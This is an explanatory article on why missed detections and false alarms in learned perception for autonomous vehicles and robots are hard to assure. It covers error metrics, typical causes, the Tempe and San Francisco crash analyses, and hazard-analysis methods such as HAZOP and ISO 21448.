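# Why false positives and false negatives in the perception of autonomous systems are hard to assure

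## What perception components do and what assurance means

Self-driving cars, mobile robots and unmanned underwater vehicles steer using information about their surroundings from a perception component. This software turns camera images, radar echoes or laser range measurements into statements about objects and their positions, such as "pedestrian, 48 metres ahead, at the left kerb". It is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples. It sometimes misses people, reports objects that are not there, or mistakes one kind of object for another. Before such a vehicle goes into service, engineers have to show that these mistakes are rare enough or harmless enough, and someone else has to judge whether they have shown it.

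Driverless vehicles existed before the problem of assuring perception. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of London's Docklands Light Railway, where trains hardly need to recognise what lies ahead because physical barriers keep people off the tracks and a signalling system controls the traffic. A car on a public road does need to recognise what lies ahead, as do the aircraft in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025), which uses a camera to spot No Entry signs while taxiing, and the underwater vehicle used as a case study in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021).

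### One car approaching a crossing

McDermid and colleagues describe an autonomous system as a loop of four steps: sense, understand, decide and act. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of such a system. A self-driving car approaches a pedestrian crossing in a British town, in daylight, at 60 km/h. For the sensing step, a stereo camera above the rear-view mirror takes 30 images a second. Each image, together with the output that the software computes from it, makes one frame, and the car travels a little over half a metre between frames.

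Understanding begins with a neural network that draws a box around each pedestrian in the image. A box in a single image does not show whether the person is walking towards the road or away from it, so a further stage, the understanding function, links the boxes from frame to frame and may predict where each person will go. The result is the world model, the system's internal picture of its surroundings. Planning software uses the world model to decide whether to brake, and any braking changes what the camera captures next.

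Gauerhof and colleagues required the detector to identify everyone on or close to the crossing, and to place them within 50 centimetres of their true position, when the car is 50 metres away. They gave 50 metres as the distance for a comfortable stop. That looks generous, because at their assumed braking rate of 20 km/h per second, a car travelling at 60 km/h stops in three seconds and about 25 metres. At full speed, the car covers the other 25 metres in a second and a half, or 45 frames. They also allowed the detector to miss a pedestrian in one frame out of five, because the next stage ignores changes that last a single frame. Other trackers tolerate more missed frames. The one in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) drops an object only after nine missed frames in a row. In the paper's test case, where a car has stopped ahead, five further missed frames lead to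 a crash.

The planning software has to treat the world model as true because it has no other source to check it against. Molloy and McDermid (2022) build their safety analysis on this fact in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*. A driver who distrusts a parking camera can look out of the window, but the planner receives only the merged output of whatever cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) the car carries. A planner with no bugs can therefore drive straight at a pedestrian who is missing from the world model.

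*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) uses simulations to show that a brief failure to detect a vehicle can cause a crash. On a simulated highway, the vehicle ahead disappeared from the perception output for more than 0.4 seconds (12 frames at 30 images a second) and then reappeared. The controller treated it as a newly detected object and started braking 0.6 seconds late on average. The car crashed in 27.3% of the runs. That rate is specific to the simulation, but the mechanism is not unusual.

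### Misses, false alarms and wrong labels

A false negative, or miss, is a real and relevant object that the perception component does not report. A false positive, or false alarm, is a reported object that does not exist, which engineers also call a ghost. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) describe how each error affects the car in *MTBF Model for AVs* (MTBF means "mean time between failures"). After a miss, the planner treats an unsafe situation as safe and does not slow down as it should. A false alarm makes it treat a safe situation as unsafe, and it may make an emergency stop. Molloy and McDermid point out that the vehicle behind can run into a car that brakes unnecessarily.

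Misclassification means that the component detects an object but gives it the wrong class. Simon Burton of Bosch gave an example in the University of York's *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning* (2018). A network may score an object as 83% pedestrian in one video frame, then as 26% pedestrian and 67% road sign in the next, though the two frames look the same to a human. If the component reports only objects that score above a detection threshold of 50%, it reports a pedestrian and then, a thirtieth of a second later, a road sign. The second report is a miss for the class "pedestrian" and a false alarm for the class "road sign". The error matters even though the car has detected an object, because the understanding function uses the class to predict movement and would expect a road sign to stay still. Molloy and McDermid cite the fatal collision of an Uber test vehicle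 in Tempe, Arizona, where US investigators listed a wrong prediction of this sort as one of the factors.

Counting errors requires a reference, called the ground truth. Human labellers usually provide it by drawing the correct boxes, and a scoring program then matches the component's boxes to theirs. The matching rule affects the count. If the component places a pedestrian three metres to the left of where she stands, the program may find no box near her and one box with nobody in it. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) observes that a single large position error then counts as both a miss and a false alarm.

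A confusion matrix sorts the outcomes into four cells. An hour of driving at 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames, and a perception component might check each one for a pedestrian at a crossing ahead. If 20 pedestrians appear during the hour, one at a time, and each stays in view for five seconds, 3,000 frames contain a pedestrian and 105,000 do not. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a published safety case for a pedestrian emergency brake, allows a miss rate of at most 7% within 50 metres and false positives in at most 0.1% of images. These limits can serve as the error rates in this example.

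| | Detector reports a pedestrian | Detector reports none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian present | 2,790 | 210 (misses) | 3,000 |
| No pedestrian present | 105 (false alarms) | 104,895 | 105,000 |
| Total | 2,895 | 105,105 | 108,000 |

Recall is the share of frames with a pedestrian in which the detector reports one, here 2,790 out of 3,000, or 93%. The miss rate is the remaining 7%. Precision is the share of reports that are true, 2,790 out of 2,895, or 96.4%. The false-alarm rate is the share of empty frames in which the detector reports a pedestrian, 105 out of 105,000, or 0.1%. Accuracy is the share of all frames that the detector gets right, 99.7%. This figure is misleading because a detector that never reports a pedestrian would still score 97.2%.

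Precision can also mislead, because it depends on the operational profile, meaning how often each kind of situation occurs in real use. If the same car moves to a quieter road, where it meets two pedestrians an hour instead of 20, and its miss rate and false-alarm rate stay the same, the detector makes 279 true reports and about 108 false ones, and its precision drops to 72%. A precision figure from one town is therefore a poor guide to precision in another town with a different profile.

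The yes-or-no question per frame is a simplification. A real detector can put a box anywhere in the image, so the number of boxes it correctly omitted (the cell with 104,895 in it) has no natural value. Researchers often divide false alarms by the number of images instead. Gauerhof and colleagues, for example, plotted their detector's miss rate against its false positives per image.

### Counting per encounter and per hour

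False-negative and false-positive rates have different denominators, because a system can miss an object only when one is present but can raise a false alarm on an empty road. *CODEI* (2025), a method for designing a robot's perception and planning together, defines the false-negative rate as the probability of missing an object when one is present, and the false-positive rate as the probability of a false detection when none is.

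Counting frames is a poor way to measure either error, because errors cluster. The 210 missed frames in the example could be spread evenly over the 20 pedestrians, with ten or eleven scattered misses each out of 150 frames, and a decent tracker would fill in nearly all of them. Or the detector could miss one person for the whole five seconds, which accounts for 150 of the missed frames, with the other 60 spread over everyone else. Recall is 93% in both cases, but in the second the car fails to detect one pedestrian in 20 at all. Such long runs of errors do occur. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a scene from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, in which a vehicle straight ahead went undetected for 38 frames and a ghost persisted for 24.

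It makes sense to count misses per encounter, as the share of pedestrians the car met that it failed to report in time. Hours of empty road then don't affect the rate. It makes sense to count false alarms per hour of driving. If each ghost object lasts 24 frames, the 105 false frames in the example amount to about four ghost objects an hour. If each lasts one frame, there are 105 of them, and the tracker will probably suppress most. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) counts this way when it evaluates collision-warning software. It merges consecutive alarms into one event, then reports false events per minute of driving and the share of collision episodes detected. It also states that the 50 minutes of driving in its validation data are too few to measure a rate as low as one false alarm per hour.

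Aviation also uses both units. In Pai's taxiing example, the limit for failing to detect a No Entry sign is 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation, while the limit for a malfunction of the whole alert is one per 1,000 flight hours. Converting between the two units requires knowing how many encounters occur per hour. A detector that misses one pedestrian in 20 produces one miss an hour on the busy road and one every ten hours on the quiet one.

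Miss rates and false-positive rates are nearly worthless without each other. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026), which deals with ground robots that must stop for people, revisits a one-participant laboratory study that found 0.0% misses and 65.0% false-positive frames. The stopping rule considered how far to the side a person stood but not how far ahead, so the 0.0% miss rate came from the rule's geometry, not from good perception. The resulting recommendation is to publish both rates with their denominators, count missed dangers as events, and run the same stopping rule on ground truth so that readers can tell a bad rule from a bad detector.

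### What it means to assure a component

The University of York's *Body of Knowledge definitions* describe assurance as "justified confidence in a property". The property here is safety, and justifying the confidence is the hard part because a detector may be good enough without anyone having the evidence to show it.

A hazard is a condition of the system that can develop into an accident through a sequence of normal events. An example is a car travelling at 60 km/h towards an occupied crossing with no pedestrian in its world model. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. For this car, it is UK roads in daylight and changeable weather, and any claim about the detector covers only those conditions. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

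Regulators now ask for that argument. On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes them as built around a safety-case approach, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) says manufacturers must demonstrate that their system poses no unreasonable risk. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained in March 2026 that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. This probably leaves manufacturers largely responsible for proposing and defending a limit on how many pedestrians their systems may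 miss.

With conventional software, engineers know how to earn this kind of confidence. Someone specifies what the function must do, programmers implement it, and reviewers can check the code against the specification. Civil aviation trusts this procedure enough that, as Pai explains, its software guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities and require more rigorous development the worse the effects of a failure would be. The procedure does not work for a pedestrian detector, because nobody can specify in pixels what a pedestrian looks like. Developers instead collect labelled images and train the network, adjusting its weights, often millions of them, until its outputs largely agree with the labels. The labelled images are the nearest thing to a specification, and they have unintended gaps. When Gauerhof and colleagues compared a public dataset with the needs of their British crossing,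 they found no umbrellas, no running pedestrians and no fog, and most of the people in the images were far closer than 50 metres. Reviewers cannot read the network's weights to find out how it would handle these missing cases.

None of this makes the network random. Pai notes that a trained network that has stopped learning gives the same output for the same input every time, so each possible image is one it always gets right or always gets wrong. Chance comes in through the images that the world happens to supply. The probability of failure is

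$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr(x),$$

where $\Pr(x)$ is how often image $x$ turns up in use, and $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ is 1 if the network gets that image wrong and 0 if it gets it right. It is a simple sum, but nobody has a list of the images that the network gets wrong, and nobody knows exactly how often each of them comes up.

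## How learned perception misses, invents and mislabels objects

A network's errors cluster around causes that engineers know fairly well. Some affect the light or echoes that reach the sensor, before the network runs. Others lie in the training examples, or in the software that turns the network's raw output into a list of objects. Errors can also arise after detection, as they did in two well-documented crashes in Tempe and San Francisco.

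### Glare, distance and things in the way

Bright reflections can make a robot detect obstacles that don't exist. *Reliability-Guided Depth Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* (2026) measured the effect on robot navigation, where software builds a map of free space from depth readings. At the lowest glare level, a standard mapping method had a false-obstacle rate of 0.009 and every run succeeded. At the highest level, the rate was 0.432, the robot made nearly seven emergency stops per 10 metres, and only 28.6% of runs succeeded. The false obstacles came from the depth readings, not from a trained detector. A method that suppressed unreliable readings raised the success rate to 91.4%.

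*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an insect landed on a car's rear camera. The software that combines the camera images into a 360-degree view then produced a giant fly that seemed to block the surroundings.

The farther away an object is, the less detail a camera captures. Through a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall is 68 pixels high at 25 metres and 34 pixels high at 50 metres. *A 360-degree Multi-camera System for Blue Emergency Light Detection* (2026) reports static tests of a detector for the flashing lights on emergency vehicles, in which the detection rate dropped sharply beyond 40 metres and fell to zero beyond 60 metres. A car travelling at 60 km/h covers 40 metres in 2.4 seconds. The detector did better at night, when it found nearly every light up to 40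 or 50 metres away, because lamps stand out against a dark background in a way that unlit pedestrians and road signs do not.

Partial occlusion, where something hides part of an object, greatly raises the miss rate even at short range. In *Occlusion for Free* (2026), a detector missed 27% of largely occluded pedestrians and 3% of fully visible ones in KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. The occluded pedestrians were 16.9 metres away on average and the others 13.2 metres, so distance probably explains little of the gap. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compared several pedestrian detectors and found that hiding any joint raised the miss rate, and that the lower body mattered most. A parked car hides the lower body of someone about to step out from behind it.

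### What training leaves out and what it gets wrong

Training reduces a network's total error over all the examples. If wheelchair users appear in only ten of 100,000 images, getting all ten wrong adds very little to that total, so the network may still miss them when training ends. If they appear in none, nothing in the training corrects the network's response to them. Gauerhof and colleagues examined a dataset with such gaps, which contained no umbrellas or running pedestrians.

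Rarity doesn't explain every missed detection, though. The detectors in *Beyond Overall Accuracy* missed people with straight arms more often than people with bent arms, although straight arms were three times as common in the data. They also more often missed people standing with their legs together, as pedestrians often do while waiting at a crossing, and people seen from the side, as a driver sees someone crossing the road. Adding images of a neglected group is sensible, but these results suggest that a developer would still have to check whether it worked.

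A network can also learn the wrong feature. Suppose nearly all the pedestrians in a training set are walking on the stripes of a crossing. Stripes then help to predict pedestrians, and the network sees few examples that separate the two. The detector may give a low score to a person on plain asphalt, and it may report a pedestrian where a shadow falls across an empty crossing. A test set from the same streets would not expose the problem, because its pedestrians would be walking on stripes too.

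Errors in the labels do similar damage. If a labeller overlooks a person half hidden behind a van, training treats a correct detection of that person as a false alarm and adjusts the weights to suppress it. One such error among thousands of images hardly matters, but labellers tend to overlook the same sorts of people, and the network can learn to overlook them too. If the same labellers prepared the test set, the scoring program will count the network's misses as correct results.

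### How boxes disappear and scores mislead

Many detectors produce several overlapping boxes for each object, then remove the duplicates in a step called non-maximum suppression. The software keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set limit, and repeats with the boxes that remain. Overlap is usually measured as the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

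This works well until two real people overlap. If each person's box is 60 pixels wide and 150 high, and one is 15 pixels to the side of the other, the boxes share a strip 45 pixels wide and together span 75 pixels. The overlap is 45/75, or 0.6. With a limit of 0.5, the software deletes one of the boxes, even though the network had found both people. Raising the limit to 0.7 would keep both boxes, but would also let through more duplicates, which count as ghosts. Some newer detectors, including the DETR family, skip this step.

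*Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) puts pedestrians hidden by other pedestrians in a separate category, and loosens the rule for matching boxes to labels because some apparent misses in crowds may not be real ones. Leniency also makes practical sense because a car that brakes for the person in front also avoids hitting the person behind, unless the two walk off in different directions.

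The confidence score attached to each box causes trouble of another kind. In a common design, the network computes a raw number $z_k$ for each class $k$ and converts these numbers into shares that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the three classes are car, pedestrian and road sign, and a mattress lying in the road produces raw numbers of 1, 2 and 6. The formula gives "road sign" a share of about 98%. It only compares the listed classes with one another, so a high share does not mean that the object resembles anything in the training data. Molloy and McDermid warn that learned models are often over-confident on inputs that were rare in training, and that their confidence figures may not be statistically sound. Raising the detection threshold therefore does not protect against errors like this one.

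### Five detectors and a stop sign

A detector that does well on its own test images may do badly elsewhere because the data it receives in use differ from its training data. This difference, called distribution shift, can come from a new camera, a new country or a change in weather such as fog. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested five detectors under several such changes at once. All five had been trained on COCO, a general collection of labelled photographs. The team ran them on images from a car approaching a stop sign, mostly in a driving simulator and sometimes on a real road.

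At each distance they averaged the five detectors' confidence scores, counting any score below 0.20 as zero. The average had to reach 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance, and then had to stay there. They calculated the stopping distance in metres as

$$d = \frac{s\,r}{3.6} + \frac{s^2}{250\,f},$$

where $s$ is the speed in km/h, $r$ the reaction time in seconds and $f$ the friction of the road surface. At 30 mph (48 km/h), with a reaction time of one second, a car needs about 26 metres on dry asphalt and about 51 metres on wet asphalt.

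The first batch of 972 simulated scenarios combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction. Another 1,056 scenarios added harsher weather, more obstructions and altered signs. The detectors passed in many of the scenarios. Among the weather conditions, fog and a low sun impaired detection most, but obstruction alone could cause a failure. In clear weather, with a parked ambulance covering part of the sign, the average score was close to zero at the stopping distance and exceeded 0.75 only at 13.55 metres. With the same ambulance on a rainy night, the score rose to 0.68, fell to 0.55 over the next three metres, and then recovered. The team used the dry-road stopping distance throughout, so the results in rain understate the problem.

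In the real drives, a person stood in front of the sign and covered part of it, while a human driver kept control of the car. At 10 mph, the average score rose above 0.75 about 28 metres from the sign and stayed high until about 12 metres. At about 10 metres it fell from 0.85 to 0.15. It rose above 0.75 again at about 7 metres, just before the stopping distance of 6 metres.

Detection was worse on the drive at 25 mph. From 39 metres away down to the stopping distance of 19 metres, the five detectors all missed the stop sign, with little difference between their scores and an average at or near zero. The average did not pass 0.75 until just before 13 metres. A car that waited for that score and then took one second to react would have travelled another 11 metres before it started to brake.

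Engineers often run several models side by side and treat disagreement as a warning. There would have been no warning here, because five detectors that all miss a sign agree with each other, just as they would on a road without one. Their shared training data may partly explain the misses, though Vassilev and colleagues did not test this. With only one drive at each speed, we also can't tell whether speed made the difference, because the person's position, the light or motion blur could also have changed the result.

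The study is also limited to one class of object, describes selected failures without giving an overall failure rate, and uses a simulator with simplified weather and non-photorealistic images. The detectors were general-purpose models, not a car maker's own. The results are therefore a poor guide to how often a particular car would miss a stop sign. They are more useful for showing how a detector can miss one, when its confidence rises too late or drops sharply at close range.

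Some of the simulated signs had altered contrast, texture and colour to represent deliberate tampering. In clear, bright conditions, the average score for one of these signs started at about 0.65, dropped to 0.15 at 31.55 metres and had reached only 0.40 at the stopping distance. It stayed high only once the car was within about 8 metres.

The probability of failure depends on how often the images that cause failures occur. An engineer can estimate the frequency of fog from weather records, but the frequency of deliberate alterations is harder to estimate. An attacker can look for a change that has a large effect on the scores and put it where cars will encounter it, so past frequencies are a poor guide to future ones.

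### Tempe: one person, three labels

Some perception errors develop over time, so a single image cannot show them. Nascimento and colleagues ran 18,356 simulations of self-driving cars crossing a junction without traffic lights, and injected errors into the perception output in 9,661 of them. Missed objects, blind regions, phantom objects and angular drift in the reported positions all raised the odds of a collision. Delayed output did too, so a correct report can still be dangerous if it comes late. Linear drift reduced the distance to the nearest vehicle but did not significantly raise the odds of a collision.

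On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after tracking her for several seconds but failing to predict where she was going. The vehicle, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted, was travelling at about 44 mph at night when the woman pushed her bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s Highway Accident Report reconstructs what the system recorded.

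| Seconds before impact | Class assigned | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not on the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
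| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully on its path |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and the typical goal for its class. It normally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object of class "other" and treated it as stationary. Each time the class changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. Because the labels kept changing, the system repeatedly lost the record that would have shown her moving sideways towards the SUV's lane. When a label lasted long enough for a new record to build up, the software used the assumed goal and predicted that she would move along the road instead of across it.

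The NTSB's timeline contains only the labels vehicle, bicycle and other, and its report states that the system "never correctly classified the pedestrian", although the trade publication Smart Cities Dive listed "pedestrian" among the labels. Even with the right label, the system might not have predicted that the pedestrian would cross. The software did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so it could predict such a crossing only from observed movement, and only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

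At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the system recognised an emergency. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking because the company was worried about false alarms. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer avoid the crash. The system was designed not to brake hard if doing so would only reduce the force of a collision, so it began slowing gradually and sounded an alert. The SUV hit the woman at 39 mph.

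The crash also involved failures outside perception. The safety operator had been streaming a television show on her phone, and Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. Investigators calculated that full braking would have stopped the car in time if it had started within 3.5 seconds of the first detection.

The system tracked the pedestrian until the crash, so it would have scored well on a test that measured only detection. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, and to allow for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. It also phased out the braking delay.

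### San Francisco: a wrong account of the impact

The label mattered much less in the crash of a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. Cruise (2024) released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. A human-driven Nissan struck a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of the Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car had tracked her correctly until shortly after the Nissan hit her, but its planning did not account for the possibility that the Nissan would hit her.

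She landed in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her. The car started braking 0.25 seconds before contact and hit her at 18.6 mph. Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid this collision, and that a reasonable human driver probably could not have either.

The car then stopped, less than two seconds after the impact. If it had stayed there, the perception error would have had far less serious consequences. Its collision software estimated the location of the impact partly from the object track, the system's running estimate of the pedestrian's position, which no longer matched where she was. The software classified the collision as a side impact, although the front bumper had struck her.

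A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop. For a side collision, the car was programmed to pull over in the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map had the lane edge in the wrong place, and the software did not classify the position as a suitable place to stop. The car moved off again and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 mph.

Her feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the left side throughout. The system briefly detected her legs but neither classified nor tracked them. The car finally stopped because its left rear wheel was rotating differently from the others, which put it into a state reserved for malfunctions. Exponent observed that an attentive human driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

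Exponent found that the car's intermittent classification of the pedestrian did not contribute to its movement after the impact, because its collision software treated any non-vehicle object as a possible pedestrian. Uber's software, by contrast, changed its prediction whenever the label changed. The same labelling error can therefore be harmless in one vehicle and fatal in another, so engineers cannot judge its danger by examining the detector alone.

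### Why reading the weights does not help

Uber's engineers could find and change the rule that discarded an object's earlier positions when its label changed, because somebody had written it. Anyone who read the rule could ask what would happen to a pedestrian whose label kept changing. If a trained network assigns the labels, engineers can't correct a wrong label the same way, because no line of code tells the network to call a woman with a bicycle a vehicle.

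In ordinary code, a reviewer can read the condition for each branch and compare it with the requirement. If a program should brake for objects closer than 50 metres and a programmer has typed 15, the reviewer can see the mistake. A neural network has something like branches too. In a common design, each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. A layer of 1,000 such units has up to $2^{1000}$ combinations of active and inactive units. Each combination works like a separate path through a program, but none has a description such as "pedestrian, side view, legs hidden".

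The reviewer also has no specification to check the weights against. A weight of 0.13 is neither right nor wrong by itself, and the same weight may help the network find thousands of pedestrians and miss one. This also makes faults hard to repair. A programmer can change the 15 to 50 and leave the other lines alone, but retraining a network to find the missed pedestrian changes many weights at once and can introduce errors on images it used to get right. Engineers therefore mostly look for these faults by searching for situations that trigger them, rather than by inspecting the weights.

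## Searching for error modes, and why the list stays incomplete

Engineers were using failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) long before vehicles used neural networks. They go through a system component by component and write down how each one can fail and what would happen if it did. A wheel-speed sensor, for example, has one simple job, so its list of failures is short. It can send no signal, a frozen value or a noisy one. The engineers trace each failure to its effect on the brakes and add a safeguard where the effect is dangerous.

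Hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) looks at what flows between components. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) traces it to the chemical company ICI, which developed it for chemical plants in the early 1970s. A team of specialists combines an item with one of its properties and a prompt, called a guideword. For example, "valve", "flow" and "too much" lead the team to ask what could cause too much flow and what damage it could do. Software engineers later applied the guidewords to flows of data.

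HAZOP and FMEA both need a known function to compare failures with. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) points out that HAZOP assumes problems arise only when something deviates from the intended design. FMEA works best when each component has only a few ways to fail. A pedestrian detector can only miss a person, report one who isn't there or assign the wrong class, but the inputs that cause these errors are hard to list. A dead sensor has a broken wire or a failed chip, but a network that misses a pedestrian usually has no such fault. Instead, its weights produce the wrong output for that image. The intended design is also vague. The developers may never have decided whether the detector should report a person on a poster, or a passenger halfway out of a parked car.

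*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) still recommends HAZOP while the design is abstract and FMEA once engineers know the properties of the actual components. One of its examples is a passenger shuttle that uses cameras to keep its distance from the footpath. The cameras work badly in strong, low sunlight, so the shuttle may drive too close. The engineers already know which condition causes this failure, but for a trained network they usually have to discover the conditions that cause failures.

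### Ten guidewords for a perception system

Molloy and McDermid adapted HAZOP for this search. Their ten guidewords describe ways in which the world model can differ from the real scene.

| Guideword | Meaning for perception | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No or not | A relevant object is missing | A detector misses pedestrians partly hidden by trees |
| More | Several reported objects are not relevant or not there | An aircraft taxiing system takes joins in the concrete for painted lines |
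| Less | Several real objects are missing | A detector finds three pedestrians in a group of five |
| As well as | An object appears that does not exist | A Tesla displays a cloud formation as a crossing truck |
| Part of | An element of the scene is missing | Software recognises only part of the road as drivable |
| Other than / instead | The class is wrong | A Tesla takes the moon for an amber traffic light |
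| Reverse | A value has the wrong sign | A pedestrian who is walking away seems to approach |
| Early | The report comes sooner than safety requires | The car reacts when it has no need to |
| Late | The report comes too late for a safe response | A pedestrian appears when the car can no longer stop |
| Intermittent | An object or its class comes and goes | The label changes repeatedly, as in the Tempe crash |

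The classical list has eleven guidewords. Molloy and McDermid dropped "before" and "after" because planning depends on what the world model contains, not the order in which objects entered it. They added "intermittent" after looking at real malfunctions. They accept that several of the words overlap and might reduce to "false positive" and "false negative". The words about timing are probably the most clearly useful, since a test on single images can't reveal a late or flickering report.

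The analysis begins with a driving scenario, including the type of road, the goal, and what would count as success or failure. The team then picks a vehicle function and one piece of information it needs, applies each guideword to that information, and records the results in a nine-column table. The row below comes from their analysis of a lane-keeping system, with the columns listed from top to bottom.

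| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Automatic lane centring |
| Parameter | Recognition of lane markings |
| Guideword | Other than / instead |
| Deviation | The software takes other markings for lane markings |
| Hazard | The car follows a path that does not match its lane |
| Situation | A-road (a British main road) |
| Consequences | The car may drive in a bus or cycle lane and hit someone |
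| Causes | Misread camera data, camera values out of range, surroundings that obscure the markings, or a conflict with stored data |
| Derived safety requirement | Compare the detected lane with the map and the paths of vehicles ahead; if they disagree, slow down and alert the driver |

Molloy and McDermid left the last column out of their printed tables, so the requirement in this row is only an illustration. They do discuss one for the cruise-control part of the same system. If a forward-facing radar reports a negative distance to the car in front, which is physically impossible, the system should detect and reject the value. They mention a medical device that caused two deaths partly because it did not respond to impossible values, so this requirement is worth writing down even if it sounds obvious.

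Believable errors are harder to deal with. The line beside a cycle lane is a real painted line in a plausible place, so a simple range check would accept it. Hawkins and colleagues suggest an extra guideword, "erroneous but credible", for such errors.

In the causes column, "incorrect interpretation of camera data" appears in row after row. A chemical engineer who finds "too much flow" can name the valve that sticks open, but the analysts here know only that the network may misread a marking, and can't say which markings or in what light. The table is therefore more useful for deriving requirements for the rest of the vehicle than for predicting when the network will fail.

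The result also depends heavily on who takes part in the analysis, which *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) describes as a weakness of HAZOP in general. A team that applied "intermittent" to the class label in Uber's software would have found the danger only if someone on the team knew that the tracker discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed.

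### A checklist of visual hazards

In *CV-HAZOP* (2015), Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues examined in more detail the conditions that make images difficult. They followed the light from its source through the air to the objects, and then through the lens and electronics to the algorithm. Along this path they defined 52 parameters, such as the texture of an object or the transparency of the air, and combined each with 17 guidewords. For example, "texture" and "no" give an object with a uniform surface, on which a stereo camera can't match points between its two images. The work took a year and produced 947 entries.

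To try out the checklist, six experts picked the 289 entries relevant to stereo vision and looked for them in three public test sets. They found 34, 57 and 76, so even the best set contained only about a quarter. The hazards did matter, since the error rates of six stereo algorithms in the image areas the experts had marked were 1.05 to 2.23 times those for the whole image.

These were stereo-matching algorithms, not pedestrian detectors, but gaps in the test sets would be a problem for either. The list was also incomplete after a year of expert work, since *Test data for dependable computer vision applications* (Zendel, 2023) reports more than 1,000 entries.

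### Triggering conditions and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise when no part is broken but the specification or performance is inadequate. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults. ISO had a working draft of a second edition of ISO 21448 in July 2026.

A central idea in the standard is the triggering condition, which *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) describes as a specific condition of a scenario that sets off a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. In an example from *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), a car passing parked vehicles cannot predict what hidden pedestrians will do. That inability is the system's weakness, and a pedestrian standing in the hidden area is the triggering condition. Separating the two is useful because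 each suggests a different remedy. The developers could add labelled hidden areas to the training data, or make the car slow down beside parked vehicles.

False positives can be triggered too. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) discusses a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If the perception software wrongly classifies a road as suitable, a driver may let go when the car still needs manual steering. A conventional analysis rated this function as needing no special safety measures because the driver remains responsible, but an analysis under ISO 21448 found a potentially unsafe scenario in it.

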